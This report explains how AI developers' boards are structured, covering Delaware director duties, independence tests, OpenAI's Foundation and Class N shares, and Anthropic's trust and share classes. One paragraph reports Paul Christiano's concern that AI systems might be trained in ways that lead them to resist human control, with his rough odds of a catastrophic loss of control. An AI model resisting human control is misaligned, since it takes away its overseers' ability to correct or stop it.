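# The Boards of AI Developers: Structure, Directors' Incentives and Public Accountability

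## What does a board do, and when does a director count as independent?

A board of directors is the group that holds legal authority over a company. It appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the company's largest decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, all have boards. Their directors may have to settle questions few other boards face, such as whether a new model is safe enough to release, and some must also weigh a stated public mission against investors' returns.

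The public therefore has an interest in what those directors stand to gain or lose, and in whether any of them are free of ties to the company. Corporate law has established terms for both. Many of these terms come from Delaware, the US state where OpenAI and Anthropic, like a large share of American companies, are incorporated.

### What the board decides and what it leaves to managers

Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places a corporation's business under the management or direction of its board. In large companies, executives nearly always run the business from day to day under the board's direction. The board sets long-term plans and hires and fires the senior officers, according to the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*. Some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent. A vote normally passes with a majority of the directors present, so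 a single dissenting director cannot block it. The board may also delegate most of its powers to a committee, which can have just one member.

Directors get most of their information about the company from the people they supervise. The Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from officers and employees, although *The Delaware Way* adds that directors should read such reports critically. At an AI developer, the staff who test a model for dangerous abilities usually work under the chief executive, and a board voting on a release will often rely on a summary that managers wrote.

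In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court set a minimum requirement for this arrangement. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for informing the board itself about the central risks of the business. The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, so the central risk was food safety.

### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

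Directors have two main legal obligations, called fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to make informed decisions. Courts find a breach only when directors were grossly negligent, and even then a company's charter may exempt them from paying damages. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and to put its interests above their own. No charter can waive liability for disloyalty. Examples of disloyal conduct in *The Delaware Way* include unfair deals in which a director has an interest and unreasonable steps to keep a board seat.

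Whether directors had conflicts of interest often determines how closely a court reviews their decision. Judges do not usually examine whether a decision was wise. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted properly if a majority had no conflicting interest and the directors decided with due care and in good faith. If most of the board had a conflict, the presumption may no longer apply, and the directors may have to prove that the deal they approved was entirely fair to the company.

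The threat of personal liability is weaker than this may suggest. In August 2026, Delaware's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, decided a case called Dodiya. The law firm Debevoise calls the facts egregious in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026), but the judge still dismissed most of the directors from the suit because the company's charter shielded them.

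### Ordinary companies, public benefit corporations and charities

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may consider employees, customers or the wider public only to the extent that this serves the stockholders' financial interests. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

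The same subchapter gives outsiders little means of enforcing this duty. Directors owe no duty to people merely because they benefit from the company's public mission. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors strike the balance. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. A director meets the duty if the decision was informed, disinterested and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. The company must report on its mission every two years, but only to its stockholders unless its charter or bylaws provide for more.

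Delaware judges first applied these provisions to a sale of control in July 2026, in Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes the case in detail. MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, was running short of cash. Two of its lenders, who already held about a quarter of its common stock, offered a rescue that could raise their stake to about 85%, at $2.25 a share compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. When directors of an ordinary company sell control, they must seek the best price reasonably available. The court held that this rule, known as Revlon after an earlier case, does not apply to PBC directors, because the statute requires them to weigh more than price.

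The ruling gives a mission-minded board considerable room to accept less money, but it is much less informative about whether MPower's directors balanced the three interests in the statute. The plaintiffs challenged only the search for a better price. They never alleged that the directors ignored students or the mission, and Cooley points out that the board won because of that omission. The statute also assigns no weights to the three interests, so a board that favors profit can use the same protection as one that favors its mission.

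A charity has no stockholders, and its directors owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose. State attorneys general usually enforce this duty. Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) explained in *Turner v. Victoria* that in California a fellow director can also sue to remedy a breach of the charitable trust or to recover damages for self-dealing. The court held that the director may continue the suit after losing the board seat, so a board cannot end a case by voting out the person who brought it.

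### Recusal

Recusal means stepping out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. At MPower, the directors appointed by the lenders recused themselves from the vote on the rescue, and a committee of three unconflicted directors took over.

Delaware law encourages recusal but does not strictly require it. The conflicted director may attend, count toward the quorum and vote. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, a deal with a director's own firm is safe from challenge on that ground if the board knows the material facts and a majority of the disinterested directors approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. Approval by disinterested stockholders, or proof that the deal is fair, also suffices. Recusal works best for a conflict confined to one deal, because a director whose interest affects nearly every important decision, as an executive's does, cannot withdraw from all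 of them.

### The tests of independence

The New York Stock Exchange, or NYSE, requires most companies that list common shares there to have a majority of independent directors. Companies in which one holder or group controls more than half the votes are exempt, and a newly public company has a year to comply. The board must first determine that a director has no material relationship with the company. Certain facts then disqualify a director whatever the board concludes:

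- employment by the company within the last three years;
- more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company in any twelve months of the last three years, not counting board fees and pensions;
- a current job at another firm whose sales to, or purchases from, the company in any of the last three fiscal years exceeded $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater.

Ties to the auditor can also disqualify a director, as can executives sitting on each other's pay committees, and versions of all these rules cover close relatives. Even a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify a director, because the exchange is concerned with independence from management. Nasdaq has a similar rule with its own figures.

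Delaware judges have traditionally worked without such a list, asking instead whether anything would sway the particular director in the particular decision. The best-known example is Vice Chancellor Strine's opinion in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003). Stockholders had accused four directors of the software company Oracle, including its chief executive, Larry Ellison, of insider trading. Oracle asked two new directors to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. The two directors and their advisers interviewed seventy witnesses, wrote a 1,110-page report and recommended dropping the claims.

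Both directors were professors at Stanford University. One of the accused also taught there and had once taught one of the two professors. Another had given nearly $600,000 to parts of Stanford closely linked to one of the professors, and Ellison had been considering a $170 million scholarship programme for the university. Strine found these ties too substantial to ignore and refused to end the suit, though neither professor stood to gain money from the outcome. Oracle is a strict case because the professors had to prove their own independence, whereas stockholders who sue normally have to cast doubt on directors' independence.

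In Marchand, the stockholder did bear the burden, but the Delaware Supreme Court still took social ties into account. One Blue Bell director had spent decades rising through the company under the family that ran it, and the family had led a campaign that put his name on a college building. The court held that these facts, if true, gave reason to doubt that he could impartially decide whether to sue the chief executive, who was a member of that family. The court did not think the director's earlier vote against the executive on another matter was enough to dispel that doubt.

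Delaware's legislature then moved the other way with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which became law in March 2025 and rewrote section 144. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* (Neff, Gerber and colleagues) describes SB 21 as a response to controversial Chancery rulings and reports that opponents thought it unconstitutional. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law on 27 February 2026 (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*).

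Under Delaware's new law, if a listed company's board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, a court must presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party. A challenger can overcome this heightened presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing a material interest or relationship. A friendship can still count as a material relationship if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity, but the challenger now needs more evidence of it at the outset. The heightened presumption does not apply to unlisted companies.

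Ayers v. Foley, in June 2026, was the first case to interpret section 144's heightened presumption that a director is independent. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026), a financial company's board had granted its founder and chairman $50 million in equity, and the directors had also set their own pay. The judge extended the presumption from the deals that section 144 protects to the question of whether a stockholder may sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board to sue. According to Price Benowitz's *A New Corporate Conflict-of-Interest Law Gets Its First Court Test*, the stockholder failed to rebut the presumption for three of the five directors he challenged. He lost his claim over the chairman's grant.

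California uses a cruder test for charities. Under section 5227 of the California Corporations Code, no more than 49% of a charity's directors may be "interested persons", meaning people the charity has paid for services in the past twelve months, or their relatives. Reasonable pay for serving as a director does not count.

This cap may not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that appoints OpenAI's directors, because it is based in California but incorporated in Delaware. The scope clause, section 5003 of the California Code in its 2007 text, covers corporations organised under California's nonprofit law, some older corporations, and any that another provision expressly includes. A Delaware charity therefore seems to fall outside the cap unless such a provision exists, though this is a reading of the text, not a court ruling. A charity can always agree to a similar limit.

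### The kinds of incentive a director may have

Shares are the most familiar incentive. They give a director the same stake as other investors, which is usually considered good but is awkward when a decision sets safety against growth. Under the PBC provisions of the Delaware Code, owning shares does not alone create a conflict when a director balances profit and mission. Fees are usually smaller, but directors normally set their own. According to *Delaware Chancery Interprets New Section 144's Presumption of Disinterestedness* (2026), the defendants in Ayers conceded that this made the board's award to itself an interested transaction. A stake in a supplier or a rival can lead a director to put other interests ahead of the company's. Employment makes a director dependent on the chief executive whom the board is supposed to supervise.

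Other incentives are not financial. Friendship and gratitude called directors' independence into question in Oracle and Marchand. Concern for reputation can push a director either way, since a director may fear being blamed for a harmful product or for wrecking a valuable company. Directors who want to keep their seats have reason to please whoever can remove them, which in an ordinary company means the holders of a majority of the votes.

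A director may also have a moral or ideological commitment, such as a belief that advanced AI endangers humanity or that delaying it causes deaths, and may care more about that commitment than about any shareholding. The exchange's fixed bars do not cover convictions. Delaware defines a material interest in terms of a benefit to the director or a detriment avoided, and a sincere belief hardly fits that definition. Whether any of these incentives changes how directors vote is a separate, empirical question.

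### One director, several verdicts

Suppose Ms Lindqvist sits on the board of an AI developer. She owns none of its shares, but she is the chief executive of a firm that sells it cooling equipment for its data centres. Her firm's annual revenue is $80 million, including $1.5 million from the developer.

| Test | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE, fixed limit on business dealings | Passes: the limit is $1.6 million (2% of $80 million) | Sales above $1.6 million |
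| NYSE, no material relationship | Her fellow directors decide | Their view of the facts |
| Delaware, vote on renewing her firm's contract | Very probably not disinterested | A contract too small to matter to her |
| Delaware, vote on delaying a model's release | Probably disinterested | Evidence that a delay would cut her firm's orders |
| PBC protection for balancing decisions | Follows the Delaware answer for the same vote | The same facts; her lack of shares does not help her |
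| California's 49% cap, for a charity that bought from her firm | Probably not an interested person: the charity pays the firm, for goods | Any payment to her personally for services |

The NYSE limit rises with the supplier's revenue, so if her firm had revenue of $10 billion, it could sell the developer almost $200 million of equipment a year before she failed the independence test. The limit also applies to her current job. If she resigned as chief executive but kept her ownership of the firm, only her fellow directors' general judgment could stop her from counting as independent. The results are reversed for a consultant whom the company pays $50,000. The consultant passes the fixed NYSE limits, but California would count the same payment from a charity toward its cap.

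The two Delaware rows differ because the judge looks at one decision at a time. Lindqvist can deal with the contract by disclosing her position and recusing herself. The release is harder because any conflict depends on the developer's building plans. A delay might mean fewer new data centres and so fewer orders for cooling equipment, but she and her colleagues may not have made that connection before they vote. If the developer is listed and its board has found her independent, a stockholder who suspects such a link would need particular facts about those plans to overcome the presumption.

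## Who controls OpenAI's board?

OpenAI has two boards. One governs the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, and the other governs OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors, although it held only about 26% of the Group's shares when the present structure began in October 2025. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so when they supervise the company on the charity's behalf, they are largely supervising their own work.

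### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI filed to incorporate in Delaware as a non-stock corporation on 8 December 2015. It had no shareholders to elect directors, so the directors chose one another. According to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman*, the bylaws of January 2016 let a majority of the board add or remove members. The earliest tax filings list three directors: Sam Altman (now chief executive), Elon Musk, and an employee named Chris Clark.

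In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for its research. It capped the profits that investors could receive and reserved everything above the caps for the parent charity. Investors had no influence over the board. According to a map of the corporate structure that Fortune (2023) reviewed, the charity held full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees, Microsoft and other investors.

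The charity's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he later returned, which set off the effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC that would control the business alone. The charity would have worked on health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. Lawyers, campaigners and a former OpenAI employee wrote the statement after opposing the change.

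Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, ran his own. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI's *Our structure* refers more mildly to nearly a year of constructive dialogue with their offices.

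The old subsidiary's operating agreement required it to put the charitable mission first, but a PBC ordinarily has to balance its mission against other interests. Not For Private Gain pointed out in May 2025 that the mission would still lose its priority under the new plan unless the new company's certificate of incorporation restored it. OpenAI (2025) defended its plans in a letter to Bonta that month, saying it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to do so. The final terms restored the mission's priority only for safety and security issues.

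OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The Foundation then held 26% of the Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. The increase presumably reflects a higher valuation of the company, though new share issues may have reduced the Foundation's percentage.

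The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. In return, it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. It also lost its right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of work. OpenAI had previously excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the Foundation got a fair price, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old caps or the full terms of the warrant.

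### How Class N shares work

Only the Foundation owns OpenAI Group's Class N common stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the Group's directors. The other shareholders hold most of the economic rights but cannot appoint directors. The Foundation's power to appoint them does not depend on the size of its economic stake, so it would be the same at 5% as at 26%.

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the California Attorney General signed with OpenAI's charity, gives the Foundation several more vetoes. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or governance guidelines, to sell the company or its material assets, or to issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create other shares that can vote in director elections, except for some issues of Class B stock. Without these vetoes, the Group's board could dilute or bypass the Foundation's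 rights.

The Foundation appoints the Group's directors, but it shares the power to remove them with the other shareholders. Not For Private Gain explains that, under the Group's certificate of incorporation, a two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove a director, although the other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Based on shareholdings in October 2025, and assuming one vote per share, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would need the support of about 90% of the remaining shares, so Microsoft alone could block it. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. Shareholders who think a director is too cautious therefore have little power to remove them, but a director who expects to need those shareholders' goodwill may still take their views into account.

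Dismissing the chief executive has become harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) describes an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He says the October 2025 bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of the Group's non-employee directors, whereas previously a simple majority of the charity's board was enough. After the 2026 appointments there were eight such directors, so dismissing Altman would take six votes and any three directors could block it. The Foundation's board could in principle overcome their opposition by replacing Group directors, but that would be a much more drastic step than dismissing one executive.

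The Foundation's control lasts only while it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the Group, or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The agreement does not require his approval, so if he objected, he would probably have to go to court.

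OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock-market listing for 2027 or sooner, which would test these arrangements. Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Class N powers will survive. The listing might add less outside discipline than usual, because the Foundation would probably control most of the votes for directors, and that could exempt OpenAI from the New York Stock Exchange's rule that a majority of directors be independent. The promise to the attorneys general would then be the main requirement for an independent majority.

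### The restructuring agreements

OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 27 October 2025. The next day, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection with very similar conditions. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions on safety and charitable assets and would not oppose OpenAI's restructuring plan in court. California's charity law covers organisations from other states that do business or hold assets in California. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity.

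The most important condition is that the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. OpenAI had to write this rule into the Group's certificate of incorporation.

Suppose testers find that a new model can help users break into computer networks, and that fixing the problem would mean losing a large contract. The directors are not allowed to count the lost revenue when they decide whether to delay the release, though they may consider revenue when they set subscription prices. A proposal to halve the testing team's budget is harder to classify because it is a spending decision that affects safety. The agreement does not define "safety and security issues" except to include the decisions of the Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain also calls it regrettable that the duty does not explicitly cover lobbying,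 where profit and mission may conflict too.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board. It oversees safety and security practices for developing and deploying models across the whole enterprise. It can require measures to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The Group and the Foundation also had to sign a contract giving the SSC an effective right of approval over the Group's safety and security actions. The SSC's chair testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested at least two delays.

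The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to be a director of the Group. He can attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees, and he must receive the information its directors regularly receive, as well as any other safety information they are given. These rights matter because the SSC's veto is of little use if the committee learns of a problem too late. The exact limits of the SSC's authority are unclear because they depend partly on a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. The Foundation can change these limits if it gives the attorney general advance notice.

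A majority of the Group's directors must be independent. Employees and managers do not qualify, and neither does anyone with a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The Group's board decides whether such a relationship exists, and the directors who apply this test also benefit from a lenient reading of it. Unlike the stock exchange's rules, the agreement with California sets no fixed limits on pay or business dealings. The Group must also have three committees of only independent directors, covering audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation by September 2026 that these committees existed.

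The agreement sets no equivalent requirement for the Foundation's board. OpenAI describes all of the Foundation's directors except Altman as independent, but it did not promise the attorneys general that this would continue. No outside group elects the Foundation's directors. If the majority rule in the 2016 bylaws still applies, they choose their own colleagues and successors.

Several other conditions are meant to make the charity's supervision work in practice:

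- **Resources.** The Group must give the Foundation the staff, technology and services that it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides.
- **Training.** Directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training on their duties to each. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.
- **Public reporting.** The Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires of a PBC.
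- **Meetings.** Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior staff of the Group every quarter.

The Foundation was promised what appear to be generous resources, but there is little public evidence that it has used them for oversight. By September 2026, it had hired people to make grants and run its operations, but Not For Private Gain could find no staff dedicated to supervising the Group. The SSC's members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. The Group had not published its first annual report by then, but the first year was not over.

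The agreement has some legal force. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Still, California's attorney general relied on OpenAI's own statements about the facts. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company also signed for the charity, even though the agreement was about how the charity would control that company.

### Who sits on the two boards

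The OpenAI Foundation had eight directors before the summer of 2026, and OpenAI then announced three more. The table shows both boards after the latest of these appointments, in September 2026.

| Director | Foundation board | Group board |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair | Chair |
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Director | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman | Directors | Directors |
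| David Vélez, Robin Vince (joined July 2026) | Directors | Directors |
| Zico Kolter | Director, chair of the SSC | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano (joined September 2026) | Director, member of the SSC | Non-voting observer |

Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers, mostly in Latin America. Vince is chairman and chief executive of BNY, an American financial services company, and previously spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs. Both companies are OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation described the two men as leaders who combine ambitious innovation with disciplined governance. Their appointments added commercial experience to both boards but did not make the boards any more separate.

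Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation says that he will recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations in that government role. The recusal keeps him from judging OpenAI or its competitors' models for the government while he helps govern the company, but it does not limit his work as an OpenAI director.

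In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained why he accepted the seat. He believes that AI systems may soon automate AI research and improve very rapidly, while developers still train them in ways that could lead them to resist human control. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it "rises to the occasion". He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

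Christiano was appointed shortly before a deadline in the restructuring agreements, which gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. Delaware's version requires at least two such directors, including the SSC's chair, and Kolter and Christiano meet that condition. California's version requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit) in addition to the chair. If "current" refers to the board of October 2025, Christiano does not count, and a director from that board would also have to leave the Group's board. If it refers to the board at the deadline, Christiano is enough. OpenAI said a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only there, which fits the stricter reading to some extent.

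### The case for and against shared directors

Critics doubt that the charity can control a company when the same people direct both. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* raises the objection that the boards are virtually identical and that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Experts and advocates quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* saw many ways the for-profit company could end up in charge. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the business. That claim is too strong, since the charity's board dismissed Altman in 2023, although the decision did not last, and the SSC has since asked for releases to be delayed. But neither example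 shows that today's full Foundation board would overrule the Group.

Such a clash is unlikely because nine of the eleven Foundation directors also sit on the Group's board, and they could outvote the other two, Kolter and Christiano, on any question that reaches the full Foundation board. Kolter and Christiano have more influence on the SSC, a smaller body with its own powers, but the agreements do not bar its other members from the Group's board.

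Directors who sit on both boards have divided duties on most questions. On safety and security they do not, at least in law, because they must put the mission first on both boards. Suppose the Foundation asked the Group for thirty engineers to help the SSC check its models, and the Group's managers objected to the cost. The Foundation's board makes the final decision, but nine of its members also owe duties to the Group, which must consider its shareholders when it spends money. If all nine recused themselves, two directors would be left to decide. According to Not For Private Gain, even conscientious directors would struggle to keep such roles apart.

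OpenAI argues that sharing directors avoids fragmented governance and helps the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success "advance together". The argument has some merit, since two separate boards could issue conflicting instructions, and charity directors who never attended the company's meetings would know less about the business they had to supervise. The point about information is weaker, however, because Kolter can follow the Group's discussions as an observer without owing duties to its shareholders, and OpenAI could offer the same arrangement to more of the Foundation's directors.

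The Class N shares protect the directors whom the Foundation chooses, whatever those directors care about, so they do not guarantee that the mission will prevail either. Not For Private Gain warns that if most directors were loyal mainly to the company, the shares would chiefly strengthen those directors against large investors such as Microsoft. The group cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk.

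Critics worry about how Taylor, who chairs both boards, has described the two organisations. Lawyers in Musk's case asked him whether the charity had staff dedicated to AI safety research. According to Not For Private Gain, he replied that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety", and called the charity a "grantmaking organization". His answer suggests that he expects the company to do most of the safety work, which would leave the Foundation's board dependent on the company for much of what it knows. It does not prove that he overlooks the charity's legal power over safety, because the question was about research staff.

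## Who chooses directors at Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI?

At Anthropic, a trust whose few members own no part of the company elects four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders hold enough votes to elect the other three. Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable trust. Founders hold most of the votes at Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent company. SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, owns xAI.

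### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) so that its directors would answer to someone besides investors. Ordinarily, only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, as Anthropic noted when it set out the design in 2023. The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public interest, but the public cannot make them do so. Anthropic argued that this matters more in AI than in most industries, because many of the harms and benefits fall on people who never deal with the company. Unlike customers, these people cannot demand better terms for a risky product.

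The trust's power comes from Class T shares, which only the trust holds. These shares carry no economic rights and generally no vote on ordinary stockholder business, but they let the trust elect and remove certain board members, known as Class T directors. They also entitle the trust to notice of some actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Notice gives the trustees a chance to object or to choose different directors, but it is much weaker than the written approval that OpenAI Group needs from its Foundation for similar changes.

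The LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim, like Anthropic's, is to see that advanced AI is built and maintained responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees are therefore accountable partly to investors, whose interests they are supposed to balance against the mission.

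Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on extreme, long-range risks rather than everyday commercial strategy. For example, the trustees might make sure the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic dangers even if a rival reached the market first.

The trust gained its seats in stages. An early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021 and was due to elect its first director in 2023. That year the company amended its charter to create Class T and tied the trust's additional seats to time and money raised, though the trust would in any case elect a majority within four years. Anthropic said it delayed the seats because young companies often work best with few parties to consult and because an experimental structure needs time for corrections. A spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic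 Has An Opportunity* that the trust's rights covered one of five seats in late 2023.

In April 2026, well before the deadline, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, giving directors it had chosen a majority on Anthropic's board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the announcement to 14 April. The trust had now chosen four of the seven directors: Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent. The others were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister and company president Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

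The trust's majority did not last long in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), reports that by early October Kreps was no longer on the board and one of the trust's four seats was vacant. That left three trust-chosen directors and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would decide any vote that divided the board along those lines. The trust could regain its majority by filling the seat, so its control depends partly on how quickly the trustees fill vacancies.

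### Can the trust dismiss the chief executive?

The trust has no direct power over Anthropic's managers. The spokesperson quoted by TheWrap said that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the 2026 prospectus describes the same limit. Trustees who wanted a new chief executive would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with directors who agreed.

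When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers worried that the same thing could happen at Anthropic. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured them that it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could.

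Israel had a point in 2023, when the trust could fill only one seat, but Hadfield's answer fits the present structure better. With all four of the trust's seats filled, the board could dismiss Dario Amodei against the founders' wishes, unless the charter requires more than a simple majority. The important legal difference from OpenAI in 2023 is that Anthropic's directors must also consider stockholders' financial interests. That gives the directors a reason to hesitate, and gives stockholders a possible ground for suing if the directors do not.

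### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and may not have a financial stake in the company. Existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic" (Anthropic, 2026).

The ban on financial stakes removes the most obvious reason for a trustee to favour profit over safety, but it does less to limit other kinds of influence. Trustees who want another term presumably need their colleagues' goodwill, and the consultation gives Anthropic's leaders a say in who becomes a trustee, and so in who chooses the directors who supervise them. No outside body confirms the appointments. Like the trustees, the directors of OpenAI's charity appear to select their own successors.

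According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, four trustees were in office in late October 2026 and the fifth seat was empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
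- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October 2026.

Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Paul Christiano, another original trustee, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee. Cuéllar had left by October. This turnover may make it hard for the trustees to build up knowledge of the company, although Shah's long service provides some continuity.

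The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support this view, since all four have run or advised important institutions but none became known for AI safety research, as Christiano did. That expertise matters less for choosing directors, which calls for judgment about people, and Bernanke and Shah have had ample opportunity to develop that judgment. But the trust also advises Anthropic's board and managers on the risks of advanced AI, and a specialist would be useful for that.

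### What changed when Anthropic sold shares to the public

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company now has five classes of common stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
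|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
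| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

Each co-founder who remains in the holding company gets one vote on how to use the new Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the company's general votes. If there is no majority, the share's votes follow those of the Class A holders. New share issues do not dilute it. It expires after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the holding company.

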